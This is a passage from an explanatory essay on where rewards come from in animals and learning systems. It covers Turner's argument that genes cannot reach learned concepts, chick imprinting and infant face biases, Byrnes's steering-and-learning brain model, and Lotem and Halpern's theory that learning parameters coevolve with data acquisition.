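Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object that reinforcement learning begins with a reward whose origin it doesn't explain. Engineers supply the reward in artificial systems. The usual explanation for animals is that evolution supplied it, but Hamidi and Deacon consider this incomplete.

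They argue that selection has no objective to maximise. An organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce, and many different bodies and behaviours can do this. They also doubt that a single number can always represent an animal's goals, since an animal must keep several bodily conditions within limits and some options may not be comparable. More fundamentally, evolution requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. A full account of goals would therefore need to start with metabolism and the energy it takes to stay alive.

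The optimal reward framework can account for part of this. Singh and colleagues state that their argument requires only that some rewards give higher fitness than others, not that the best possible reward be found. Selection also acts on more than survival to reproductive age. Mery and Kawecki's flies evolved better learning because some survivors left more offspring than others.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out when one reward signal can represent a designer's preferences, so Hamidi and Deacon are right that it can't always. But selection compares inherited rewards by a single quantity, the average number of offspring. The food and water experiment shows how one reward signal can balance two needs when fitness sets their relative weights.

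The framework cannot address the point about metabolism because it takes the learner and the fitness function as given. This limits what it explains but doesn't undermine its explanation of why sweetness or exploration is rewarding. Hamidi and Deacon also suggest that competition between patterns of brain activity could produce new reward functions within one lifetime, though they acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypothetical.

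*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about value rather than the goal itself, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. A person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, although its taste hasn't changed. On this view, an animal that can reason about its rewards could discount a misleading one within its own lifetime, without selection having to change the signal.

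This doesn't explain where the underlying value comes from. The correction also works only if the animal has other evidence. De Font-Reaulx describes a learner whose real target is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar. If it learns from that signal alone, its estimates never settle on the right values, however much it eats.

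## How an inherited goal can pick out something that must be learned

Sugar is an easy target for an inherited reward. Taste signals reach the same part of the brainstem in every member of a species, so genes can shape a connection from there to the reward system. But no receptor responds to "my mother". A young forager has to learn what its own mother looks, sounds and smells like, and the connections that store this knowledge form only after birth. People also care about their reputation, which they can't see or taste. For this to be inherited, genes would have to attach a reward to an idea that a person has not yet learned.

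### Turner's argument that genes cannot reach learned ideas

Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, uses the fear of death as the main example. The argument has four steps:

1. The idea of death belongs to a model of the world that each person builds by learning, probably in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.
2. The connections in the cortex are probably close to random at first, so the neurons that come to represent death differ from person to person.
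3. To wire fear to the thought of death, genes would have to specify in advance which neurons the fear circuit should monitor.
4. They can't do this, so the fear of death must arise in some less direct way.

Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about family, status and cheating. A programmer who wanted an artificial network to value trees would have the same difficulty, because nobody can tell before training which parts of the network will represent a tree. But the nerve cells that carry signals from the senses are in predictable places, so genes could connect a crude detector for cute faces to cells in the eye and make it trigger a reward.

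The second step is the most open to doubt. Some learned abilities end up in predictable regions. For example, *Fast Detector/First Responder* (2017) describes an area on the underside of the human cortex that responds especially to faces. Turner considers whether genes could rely on such regularities, and replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas but still care about others. This shows that people can come to care about others without a circuit that checks a fixed location, but it doesn't show that sighted people lack such a circuit. Even if a region is predictable, a circuit could not identify from its location alone which neurons there represent a particular face.

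In 2022, Turner estimated a 3% to 8% chance that genes have access to several such mental events, then raised the estimate to 30% in October 2024, after machine learning researchers found a way to confine some of what a network learns to a chosen part of it.

### A crude detector that trains a precise one

A commenter on Turner's post proposes a way around the problem called proxy matching. It works roughly like this:

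1. An inherited circuit detects a simple cue that usually accompanies the target, such as a large object moving nearby.
2. When the detector fires, it directs the animal's attention to the object and sends out a training signal.
3. A second circuit, which receives input from the learned parts of the brain, learns to predict that signal.
4. The second circuit's output runs to a fixed place, where it can trigger an inherited reaction even when the detector is silent.

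Genes specify where the predictor's output goes and learning selects the inputs, so genes don't have to specify which neurons will represent the mother. The forager's error-correcting rule is enough for this learning if the detector's signal, *d*, replaces the reward.

Suppose the young forager's mother has a grey coat and a torn ear, and that *d* is 1 whenever any adult of the species is near. With both weights starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.25, each sighting of the mother halves the error. After four sightings the prediction is 0.94, with 0.47 from each feature. If learning then stops, the prediction for another grey adult with undamaged ears is only 0.47. The learned response is therefore more selective than the detector that trained it, which responds equally to both animals.

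Learning must stop, or at least slow down, because otherwise every other adult would also train the predictor, and it would become as indiscriminate as the detector. The procedure also depends on a normal start in life. If the first large moving thing it encountered were a farmer, the forager would become attached to the farmer.

### What inexperienced chicks prefer

In filial imprinting, a newly hatched chick, duckling or gosling learns the features of a conspicuous object simply by being exposed to it, and then follows that object in preference to others. The object is normally the mother, but the bird can mistakenly imprint on a box or a plastic cylinder. As little as 15 minutes of exposure is enough for chicks, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* (2021).

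To study the inherited detector separately, researchers hatch chicks in darkness and test them the first time they see anything. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato did this with 765 chicks in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005). Each chick spent six minutes in a runway with a screen at each end showing 13 moving points of light. Chicks stayed closer to points that followed the joints of a walking hen than to points that moved at random or rotated together like a solid object.

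But the chicks showed no preference for the hen over a walking cat, a possible predator, and none between the normal hen and a scrambled one, in which each point moved as before but from a different position. They seem to respond to a kind of motion that vertebrates share, in which some points keep a fixed distance from each other while others don't. In nature, a hatchling is much more likely to see its mother than a cat, so the crude cue usually works.

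Chicks also respond to shape. In 1988 Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that dark-reared chicks preferred a stuffed hen to a box covered in small pieces of hen skin. The chicks showed no preference between the hen and a rearranged one with an intact head, which suggested that the head was the important cue. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, tested this more directly by placing each chick in a running wheel between two stuffed animals for 30 minutes and recording how far it ran towards each.

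| First animal | Second animal | Chicks that ran further towards the first | Average share of running towards the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | Cut-up hen | 10 of 12 | 63% |
| Chick | Cut-up chick | 8 of 10 | 60% |
| Duck with wings covered | Duck with head covered | 10 of 11 | 66% |
| Polecat with trunk covered | Polecat with head covered | 7 of 14 | 50% |

The first three averages differed significantly from chance. The duck result is the clearest evidence that the head matters, because both ducks had a similar area covered. The polecat result does not settle whether the preference extends to mammals, because fear of a predator may have cancelled it out. All the groups were small. Even the successful stimuli attracted only about 60–66% of the running, so the preference is a bias rather than a fixed response.

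The chicks also needed some stimulation before the preference appeared. Rosa-Salva and colleagues played them music in the dark a day after hatching, and in other experiments handling or exercise had the same effect. None of these experiences could teach a chick what a hen looks like, but an inherited preference can evidently still depend on some experience to appear.

Selection could probably adjust these detectors. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* (Versace, Fracasso and colleagues, 2017) compared three chicken breeds. The breeds' preferences did not differ significantly in the first five minutes, when the chicks as a whole preferred the stuffed hen, but they did differ over the whole test. The cues can be even simpler than a head. *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* (Freeland, Emmerson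 and colleagues, 2024) found that newly hatched chicks approach red and large objects.

### How the learned preference takes over

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, explains imprinting with a detector and a predictor like those described above. He places the detector in the optic tectum, a visual area in the bird's midbrain. During a sensitive period, a stage of life when experience has an unusually large or lasting effect, the detector trains the predictor to recognise the object in view. Training then stops permanently, and the predictor's output rewards the bird for staying near that object. Byrnes calls this account speculative and says in *Excerpts from my neuroscience to do list* that he has not yet read most of the research on imprinting.

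That research supports the division between detector and predictor. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reviews experiments in which researchers destroyed a small region of the chick's forebrain. This eliminated learned preferences for artificial objects such as coloured boxes, but only weakened the preference for a stuffed junglefowl, the chicken's wild relative. The inherited preference can therefore partly survive without a region that the learned preference depends on.

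A bird can also learn something more abstract than anything the detector responds to. McCabe describes ducklings that imprinted on a pair of objects with either the same shape or different shapes. They later preferred pairs of unfamiliar objects with that relation, so their inherited drive to follow had become attached to "sameness" or "difference".

Chicks may also help build the learned representation by choosing what to look at. After 15 minutes with an object of one colour, chicks pressed a pedal to see another colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. With a real hen, a brief preference for slightly new views could lead a chick to look at her from several sides before it settled on the familiar.

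Chicks that had imprinted on a green or blue ball came to prefer a ball of the other colour after long exposure to it. In later experiments with two objects, the first preference eventually returned. A learning rate that falls without reaching zero would fit these results better than Byrnes's suggestion that training stops permanently. According to *The power of innate* (2022), the inherited bias still affects the outcome, since a preference for a natural-looking object is hard to reverse with an artificial one.

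### Faces, hands and the direction of gaze

Human newborns have a similar bias. *Face processing in animal models* (2024) reports that they turn towards faces within an hour of birth, and that they also prefer three black squares arranged like two eyes and a mouth. In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that two processes are involved. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015) describes the first, Conspec, as a mechanism below the cortex that responds to the rough layout of a face and guides the newborn's gaze. The second, Conlern, is in the cortex and learns about the faces the infant then looks at.

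The cortex is immature at birth, and some patients with damage to the visual cortex still respond to faces, so an older visual pathway is a plausible location for Conspec. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (2018) reports that at three months, infants still prefer faces but no longer prefer simple patterns with more elements at the top. We would expect this change if a learned representation replaces a crude one.

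Researchers still disagree about whether newborns have a mechanism specifically for faces. *Face Processing in Early Development* (2022) describes the rival view that newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half. The disagreement matters less for Turner's problem, because either bias would make an infant look at faces, which are the most common top-heavy pattern around it.

Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, tested whether a crude built-in cue could help a program learn to find hands. Hands are hard to find because they change shape and seldom stand out in an image. The cue was a "mover" event, in which a moving part of the image reaches a still part and makes it move or change. The program divided each video frame into small squares and looked for motion that entered a square, stayed briefly and left the square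 looking different. Detecting these events required no knowledge of hands or even objects.

The program processed about 65 minutes of unlabeled video of people moving about and handling things. About 65% of the regions it selected by mover events contained hands. Three other methods selected striking regions, likely objects or features typical of people, and fewer than 2% of the regions each one selected contained hands.

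After training on the mover regions, the program was right 97% of the time when it reported a hand, but it found only 2% of all the hands, mostly ones that were grasping something. It then followed each hand for up to two seconds to collect new shapes, and learned where hands usually are relative to the face and arms. It learned new body positions from hands it recognised by shape, and new hand shapes from body positions it already knew. After three rounds it did nearly as well as a program trained on images that people had labelled.

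The program also used mover events to learn where people were looking, since people usually look at an object as they take hold of it. At the start of each event, it stored an image of the person's face with the direction from the face to the event. To estimate the gaze direction of a new face, it averaged the directions stored with the ten most similar faces, giving closer matches more weight. On people it hadn't seen before, its accuracy approached that of two adults who judged the same images.

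One simple cue led to two concepts that it did not contain. The researchers also supplied a face detector, a tracking method and a way to use the position of the body, all of which contributed to the result. They leave open whether infants inherit a sensitivity to mover events or learn it early. One testable prediction of their account is that an infant who often sees a mechanical device move objects should come to expect hand-like behaviour from it, much as a chick can become attached to a box.

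### Byrnes's learning part and steering part

Byrnes's broader theory connects hand detection, which is a matter of perception, to Turner's question about goals. In *Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a learning part, which starts out with random connection strengths, and a steering part, which does not. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its inherited circuits supply primary rewards and other training signals, and can also act alone. For example, a mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead without having to learn that it might be a bird.

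The parts of the brain that learn and the parts that produce inherited reactions each have their own sensory processing. Visual signals go to the visual cortex for learning and to the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the optic tectum, for inherited reactions. Byrnes argues that this duplication is necessary, because genes can connect an escape reaction only to a detector in a predictable place, while no inherited detector could recognise the smell of one particular tree. Some writers instead regard the duplication as clumsy design. Smell in fruit flies fits Byrnes's argument, since odour signals go both to a learning area and to a separate area for innate responses.

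*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) proposes that an inherited circuit also controls attention and learning rate. Suppose a person is daydreaming about lunch when a spider runs across the floor. If the alarm trained a predictor immediately, the person might come to fear lunch. In Byrnes's account, the steering part first forces attention onto the spider, and the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see. The inherited circuit thus adjusts both *m* and *α* from moment to moment. Later, hearing that a spider is behind the chair is enough to alarm the person.

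### How a concern for reputation could arise

A spider at least has a characteristic look, but admiration doesn't. Byrnes proposes that the cue is another person's apparent feelings. A predictor first learns to connect a person's own experience of pleasure with the state of their body. When the steering part detects another person, it briefly reduces attention to the body's own signals. Any pleasure that the predictor then reports probably reflects how the other person seems to feel. The reaction also depends on whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels. A simplified version of the circuit is

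reward = importance × friendship × apparent pleasure

where friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. If a friend with a friendship value of 0.5 shows pleasure of 1, the reward is 0.45 in an encounter of importance 0.9 but only 0.15 in one of importance 0.3. With an enemy the sign changes, so the same circuit can produce compassion or spite.

The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or calls for attention, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about the learner. The learner is therefore rewarded mostly when other people are pleased with them, and comes to want to be liked, even though nothing in the formula refers to reputation. Byrnes uses this to explain why some people crave admiration more than they feel compassion. Their circuit may respond strongly to eye contact but weakly to people who aren't paying attention to them, so different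 data reach it.

### How precise an inherited social goal can be

Turner and Byrnes agree that genes can't attach a reward to a learned idea by specifying where the idea will be stored. They disagree about how much inherited circuits can achieve without that information. In replies to readers of the 2022 post, Turner argues that imprinting doesn't solve the access problem, because a young bird senses a moving object directly. Turner can't think of a simple cue that would reliably identify an idea such as being cheated. This implies that inherited social rewards are rough and tied to cues like faces and voices, while more precise concerns depend on learning and upbringing.

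With his circuit, Byrnes tries to identify such a cue for reputation. If the circuit exists, an inherited goal can be more precise than any sensory detector, because it can use a signal that the learned part of the brain sends through an inherited channel. The circuit would work wherever the learned idea is located, so Turner's point about people born blind is not an objection to it. But the goal can concern only what other people feel. The steering part of the brain has no signal for what they see or believe, so Byrnes predicts that no social instinct responds directly to either.

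One of Turner's readers objects that animals were regulating hunger and responding to danger long before they had a cortex. The reader argues that as newer brain areas learned to predict these bodily states, the ideas learned there would have become linked to the older goals automatically. Turner accepts that the post should have discussed this, but asks for evidence that the link extends to abstract ideas. The objection suggests that genes can influence learned ideas more than the four-step argument seems to allow, but it doesn't refute the argument, since the link still forms through learning.

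The neuroscience supports these accounts to different degrees. In chicks, brain damage can separate a learned preference from an inherited one. In rodents, groups of neurons in the hypothalamus control some innate social behaviour, which supports Byrnes's view of the steering part. There is no comparable evidence for the circuit behind reputation. Byrnes is confident about the two-part division but describes the specific social circuits as speculative and can only guess where their neurons are. Rats will free a trapped rat if they are friendly towards it, which fits the formula, but Byrnes points out that they might simply find the sound of a contented rat rewarding.

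It isn't certain that admiration is a primary reward. Byrnes argues that it is, because young children want it and adults enjoy being admired by people who can do nothing for them. But approval accompanies food and comfort from birth, so admiration could instead become a secondary reward. If so, the pleasure of being admired should fade once admiration stops predicting other rewards, and these everyday observations don't show whether it would.

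## How learning parameters must match the data that reach the learner

An imprinting chick learns from whatever its inherited detector makes it look at. A chick that learned permanently from its first glance might become attached to a passing cat, while one that needed a week of looking might lose its mother before it became attached to her. The detector and the speed of learning therefore have to suit each other. Lotem and Halpern (2012), in *Coevolution of learning and data-acquisition mechanisms*, argue that animal learning in general depends on this kind of match.

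Zoologist Arnon Lotem and computer scientist Joseph Halpern theorize that natural selection tunes an animal's data-acquisition mechanism, which determines what reaches the learner, together with its learning parameters, which determine what the learner keeps. They argue that this lets the animal learn effectively with little memory and computation, though they grant that the arrangement may look fragile.

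### How memories strengthen, fade and become fixed

*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities* (Lotem and Halpern, 2025) describes an animal's knowledge as a network of nodes and links. A node represents something the animal can notice, such as a red fruit or a hawk's cry. If one event often comes shortly before another, a link forms from the first event's node to the second's, and the animal can predict what comes next by following the links. Each node might correspond to the activity of a group of neurons, but the nodes are not themselves neurons.

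Some parts of the network exist from birth, such as a node for sweetness with a link to eating. Experience builds the rest, but genes influence how nodes and links gain and lose weight and what the animal pays attention to.

Here, a memory's weight measures how well established the memory is, whereas the weight in the forager's learning rule was a prediction of sweetness that the prediction error raised or lowered. A memory's weight rises each time the animal notices the event and falls between sightings. If the weight reaches a threshold, the memory becomes fixed and no longer fades.

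In Lotem and Halpern's example, each sighting adds 1 to the weight, the weight falls by 0.1 per minute, and the threshold is 4. If the forager sees a fruit every five minutes, the weight is 1 after the first sighting, drops to 0.5 before the second and then rises to 1.5. Each sighting leaves it 0.5 higher than the last one did, so it reaches 4 at the seventh sighting, half an hour after the first. If the forager sees the fruit only once an hour, the weight falls back to zero ten minutes after each sighting and never rises above 1.

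The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let *b* be the increase per sighting, *d* the decay per minute and *t* the number of minutes between sightings. As long as the weight doesn't fall to zero in between,

weight after *n* sightings = *b* + (*n* − 1) × (*b* − *d* × *t*)

The weight builds up only if *b* is greater than *d* × *t*, so *t* must be less than *b*/*d*. In the example, this limit is 1/0.1, or ten minutes. The threshold doesn't affect the limit, but it determines how many sightings a memory needs. If an event occurs every nine minutes, the weight grows by only 0.1 each time, so the memory needs 31 sightings over four and a half hours.

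Changing the parameters changes what the forager remembers. Suppose the event that occurs every five minutes is useful and the hourly one is a coincidence.

| Increase | Decay per minute | Threshold | Useful event, every 5 minutes | Coincidence, every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 | Fixed after 30 minutes | Never fixed |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4 | Fixed after 20 minutes | Fixed after 8 hours |
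| 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | Never fixed | Never fixed |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | Fixed at first sighting | Fixed at first sighting |

With slow decay, the forager keeps the coincidence permanently. With a small increase, it loses the useful event because the limit falls to four minutes. The best setting depends on the forest. If the useful fruit appeared once an hour and coincidences were much rarer, the settings in the second row would be best.

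The constant rate of decay is a simplification. In the fuller model in *The brain as a probabilistic transducer* (Halpern and Lotem, 2021), weak memories fade faster than strong ones, so the limit would depend on how strong a memory already was.

### Forgetting as a test of significance

Lotem and Halpern compare this decay to a test of statistical significance. Events rarely arrive at regular intervals, so even a coincidence can happen several times in quick succession. With the original settings, five sightings within ten minutes are enough to fix a memory. If a meaningless event occurs at random about once an hour, a given sighting has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a run that reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 2, three sightings within ten minutes are enough, and the chance rises above 1 in 100.

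A high threshold therefore works like a strict significance level. It reduces false memories, but the animal takes longer to learn what is real. The test also needs very little memory, because the animal stores one weight per event and not the time of each sighting.

Whether a learner fixes a sequence depends on the timing of the sightings as well as their number. In a calculation by Halpern and Lotem, a learner receives a stream of symbols. Each sighting of a sequence adds 0.4 to its weight, each other symbol subtracts 0.005, and the threshold for fixing the sequence is 1. Three sightings in a row fix an eight-symbol sequence, because they add 1.2. If 46 other symbols separate each sighting from the next, the weight reaches only 0.74 after three sightings. If each sighting adds only 0.3, even three in a row aren't enough.

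A test based only on frequency would discard rare but important events, such as an attack by a predator. Halpern and Lotem therefore let the increase in weight vary. Nodes for rewards and dangers have a high weight from birth, and anything active at the same time as one of them gains weight faster. If fright raised the increase from 1 to 4 in the example, a single experience would be enough. An inherited rule could also raise the increase in response to stress or reward, so the parameters need not stay fixed for life.

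### What attention leaves for the learner

Learning parameters must match how often the animal notices an event, which depends on its senses and attention. Clouds are common, but a seed-eating bird has little use for learning about them. If an event occurs at an average interval *t* and the animal notices only a share *s* of its occurrences, the average interval between sightings is *t*/*s*. With the original settings, the forager must notice more than half the occurrences of an event that happens every five minutes for its memory to build up steadily.

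A filter can also solve a problem that no choice of learning parameters could. Suppose a bird passes a seed every 15 minutes and a pebble every three. Any setting that lets the memory of seeds build up also lets the memory of pebbles build up, since pebbles are more common. Now suppose an inherited preference for seed-like shapes makes the bird overlook nine pebbles out of ten, so it notices one only every 30 minutes.

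| | Decay of 0.1 (limit of 10 minutes) | Decay of 0.05 (limit of 20 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Pebbles only | Seeds and pebbles |
| Filter | Neither | Seeds only |

The useful result requires both the filter and the slower decay. With the faster decay, the filter does not help. This is why Lotem and Halpern treat attention and learning parameters as evolving together. But the two changes need not appear at the same time, because slower decay alone lets the bird learn about seeds, and the filter can later remove the clutter.

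Bat species seem to differ in which cues they learn from most easily. Carter (2016), in *"Prepared learning" in bats*, describes a flower-feeding species, *Glossophaga soricina*, that learns at once where food is. But in one experiment, these bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose the correct one of two shapes 85% of the time, because they couldn't ignore which side each shape was on. An insect-eating Natterer's bat instead favored shape. After accidentally sliding into a round bowl of mealworms, it kept returning to the bowl. Offered a choice, it attacked the empty round bowl 20 times and a square bowl with about 250 live mealworms only twice.

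Flowers stay in place and insects don't, so both biases suit what the bats eat. They also fit a hypothesis by the bat researcher York Winter that animals learn places faster if their food is stationary and sensory cues faster if it moves. But the experiments used different methods. The second also began with a single bat, though later researchers trained four more of its species to associate shapes with food.

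### Rats, flies and prepared learning

The classic example of prepared learning comes from experiments on rats by the psychologist John Garcia and colleagues in 1966. *Origins of Knowledge* describes how the rats associated sickness more easily with tastes, and electric shocks more easily with lights and sounds. The speed of learning depended on the pairing of cue and outcome. If tastes had simply been more noticeable, the rats should also have associated them more easily with shocks.

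The rats could also connect a taste with sickness that came hours later. At the rate of decay in Lotem and Halpern's example, a single taste would leave no trace after ten minutes. If their theory is right, the time over which two events can become linked must differ between kinds of events. In nature, food often causes sickness after a delay, while the cause of sudden pain is usually present when the pain starts.

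This explanation is plausible, but nobody observed the evolution of the rats' bias. The biologist Aimee Dunlap told UMSL (2014), her university's news site, that earlier explanations of prepared learning were only hindsight. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) instead made a prediction and tested it by controlling which cues were reliable.

They used the egg-laying test with bitter quinine again, but this time the two sites differed in both colour and odour. In one set of fly populations, colour always indicated which site to avoid, and odour was only half as reliable. In another set, odour was the reliable cue. In two further sets, the cues were either both reliable or both unreliable. Each set had ten populations, according to Carter.

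After 40 generations, flies from the populations with reliable odours had become better at learning to connect quinine with odour and worse at connecting it with colour. Flies from the populations with reliable colours evolved the opposite bias. The experimenters chose which cue was reliable, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between species. It shows that selection can match what an animal learns easily to the data its ancestors received.

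The experiment doesn't confirm the rest of Lotem and Halpern's theory. Dunlap and Stephens varied how reliable the cues were, not how often the flies encountered them, and their prediction didn't require a network or a threshold for permanent memory. Flies that learn better about odour might also do so because they pay more attention to odours, gain more from each experience of one, or forget it more slowly.

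### Dangers that experience cannot teach

Some data never reach a learner because the experience that would provide them would kill it. *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* (Lindström, Selbing and Olsson, 2016) simulated 100 animals that repeatedly chose among ten options, each with a reward between 0 and 20. Up to seven options were dangerous, and choosing a dangerous one killed the animal half the time.

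An animal that survived a dangerous choice received the reward as usual. Its experience could therefore teach it that the option was good, since the animals with the opposite experience were dead. The animals learned with the forager's error-correcting rule at a fixed learning rate of 0.3. Ten genes added an inherited preference *P* to the learned value *Q* of each option:

chance of choosing an option ∝ exp(*Q* + *P*)

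If two options had the same learned value, a preference of 2 for one made it about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as the other. Lindström and colleagues call this preference preparedness. But it affected what the animals chose, not how fast they learned, so it is an innate prior, unlike the prepared learning of the rats and flies.

Two more genes allowed social learning. One let an animal learn from the result of another animal's choice at each step, and the other let it pass its learned values on to its offspring. Seeing another animal die counted as a reward of −1,000, so one observed death could lower an option's expected value from 10 to −293. Inheriting values from parents could not transmit this information on its own, because surviving parents had never experienced a fatal result.

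Preparedness and social learning often evolved together. Animals with preparedness collected smaller rewards, because they kept to certain options even when others had become better, but they also died far less often. As the number of dangerous options increased, the animals evolved stronger preferences for safe ones. In stable environments, preparedness weakened selection for social learning, because animals could inherit a suitable preference.

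When the dangers themselves changed over time, animals with both kinds of social learning took over, and preparedness contributed little. These simulations had only one dangerous option at a time, because populations with more died out. Social learning also carried no penalty and was error-free, which probably made it more successful than it would be in nature. The simulations show that selection can supply information missing from an individual's own experience, but because the learning rate was fixed, they can't show whether learning parameters evolve to suit the data.

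### How behaviour and culture change the data

In Lindström and colleagues' simulation, the data each animal received depended partly on what others did. An animal's own behaviour also affects the data it receives. A forager born with a preference for red fruit visits more red fruit and so learns more about it. In Halpern and Lotem's network, existing knowledge also directs attention. If a learner already knows the sequence BC, then A and D gain more weight when it encounters ABCD. What an animal inherits thus affects its first data, and what it learns from those data affects which data it picks up later.

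Culture can change the data for a whole population. Suppose young animals see an adult crack a nut about once an hour, too rarely to remember it with the original settings. If adults begin cracking nuts in front of their young every five minutes, the young can learn the technique without any genetic change. If adults crack nuts only every 12 minutes, the memory still doesn't build up. Selection might then favour a decay of 0.08, which extends the limit to 12.5 minutes. Slower decay would also preserve more coincidences, so a better solution might be a larger increase only while an adult is demonstrating.

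Lotem, Halpern, Shimon Edelman and Oren Kolodny developed this argument in a 2017 *PNAS* paper. Lotem told Medical Xpress (2017) that culture affects the evolution of cognition through "small modifications of evolving learning and data acquisition mechanisms". Language and toolmaking gave people new data to learn from, and people whose attention and memory suited these data would have benefited more. Halpern and Lotem add that selection could then favour brains with more room for the networks that such learning builds. They connect this to the Baldwin effect and argue that extra neurons bring no advantage unless they are needed.

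Human memory for order may be an example. People quickly learn to distinguish the sequence AB from BA, while other animals need hundreds of trials and may still choose correctly only 60–85% of the time. Stefano Ghirlanda and colleagues suggest that humans have a different mechanism for remembering sequences. Lotem and Halpern argue that the mechanism is similar but that language and other cultural innovations favoured different parameter settings. The difference in performance fits both explanations and doesn't show that culture came first.

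### What would count against the theory

A mismatch between parameters and data can explain almost any failure after the fact. In Naamani and colleagues' experiment, fruit bats did poorly when the feeders swapped every hour, and the proposed reason was that wild fruit trees don't change that fast. If the bats had succeeded, selection for flexibility could have explained that too. Lotem and Halpern similarly suggest that cleaner fish vary in their ability to learn which clients to serve first partly because test conditions differ from those in which the fish evolved. Such explanations are testable only if researchers measure the data first and predict the behaviour from them.

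Stevens, Marewski and colleagues (2016), in *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, show how to do this. They build on work by the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler, who proposed that memory keeps what an animal is likely to need again. In one formula from this line of research, the odds of needing a piece of information depend on how long ago each past encounter with it was:

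odds = 1/*t*₁ᵏ + 1/*t*₂ᵏ + … + 1/*t*ₙᵏ

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the times since each encounter, and *k* sets how quickly old encounters lose importance. With *k* at 0.5, encounters 1 and 4 days ago give odds of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. Encounters 4 and 16 days ago give a probability of 43%.

Anderson and Schooler found that the probability of a word appearing in *New York Times* headlines rose linearly with how often it had appeared in the previous 100 days. The probability fell with the time since the word's last appearance, steeply at first and then more slowly. Human memory follows similar patterns. Another group recorded the social contacts of 40 people for 100 days and found the same two relationships. Stevens and colleagues then found them in 19 years of observations of chimpanzees' contacts, and existing data on chimpanzee memory also matched them.

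These results support the idea that forgetting suits the data, but humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar patterns of contact. They could have inherited the same kind of memory from a common ancestor, without selection tuning it to either species' social life. A stronger test would use a species whose contacts follow a different pattern. Finding that its forgetting still followed the human curve would count against the theory.

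The simple model has a problem with the spacing effect, the finding that learning sessions spread over time often produce more lasting memories than the same number packed together. Lotem and Halpern say that their process resembles this effect, but their example implies the opposite. A longer gap only allows more decay, so a fixed number of sightings always builds the most weight when they come close together. Several sightings in a row may also reflect a single chance event, so a good test of significance should count them for less. The model could accommodate this if a sighting added less weight when it soon followed another, but that would add another parameter to fit.

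Lotem and Halpern accept that their theory is probably not exactly right in its details, but they maintain that fine-tuning must be part of cognitive evolution. This general claim is hard to refute, since any evolved learner has parameters that worked well enough for its ancestors, but the specific claim that parameters suit a particular data distribution could be shown to be false.

Experimental evolution could test this theory. Researchers could keep some fly populations in conditions where useful experiences come close together and others where they come far apart, with the cues equally reliable in both. Mery and Kawecki's flies evolved slower forgetting within a few dozen generations, so the necessary genetic variation probably exists. After selection, they would test each population under both conditions. The theory predicts that each would learn best with the timing its ancestors experienced.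 If one population learned better under both, selection would have improved learning in general without producing the match that the theory requires.

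## What simulations show when data and learning parameters are tuned together

In a simulation, researchers can change how often events occur and how a learner responds to them, then see which combinations work. Lotem and colleagues have done this for foraging animals, for fish that choose between clients, and for language. They designed the learners and compared how well each one did. This can show which settings would give an animal an advantage, but not whether selection would produce them. Kozielska and Weissing instead let the learning rate and the length of the learning period mutate under selection.

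### Learning a sequence backwards from food

An animal that must perform several actions to reach food can learn them by chaining, in which each step that predicts reward becomes rewarding itself. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) argue in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* that chaining and inherited predispositions may be enough to explain how most, if not all, non-human animals come to behave nearly optimally.

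In their model, every situation has an inherited primary reward *r*. It is positive for eating, negative for injury and slightly negative for a neutral state such as waiting. Experience adds a secondary reward *s*. When an action takes the animal into a new situation, the model updates the value *v* of that action and the secondary reward *s*₀ of the situation the animal has just left:

Δ*v* = *α* × (*r* + *s* − *v*)

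Δ*s*₀ = *α* × (*r* + *s* − *s*₀)

Here *r* and *s* belong to the new situation, and the two updates can have different learning rates. Without *s*, the first formula would be the forager's error-correcting rule, which can learn only the last action before the food.

In one simulation, an animal could take a reward of 1 immediately or wait for a reward of 5, with a penalty of 0.2 for a state without food. Both learning rates were 0.1. At first the animal seldom waited. The first time it waited and then took the large reward, the waiting state gained a secondary reward of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If we ignore whatever follows the meal, three such successes raise this to 1.36, or 1.16 after subtracting the penalty, which is more than the small reward. The animal gradually learned to wait instead of taking the small reward.

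Enquist and colleagues set these parameters by hand. They showed mathematically that if the learning rates are small enough, the learned values come close to the total reward that follows each action. The animal then behaves almost optimally, apart from the occasional exploratory choice. They assumed that the animal always recognises its situation and has enough time to learn.

### How long chaining takes

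Time seriously limits learning, because the animal must first reach the reward by chance. Suppose a task takes *l* steps, the animal has *m* behaviours to choose from at each step, and any mistake sends it back to the start. The table gives approximate learning times for four steps and ten behaviours, assuming one reward is enough to learn an action.

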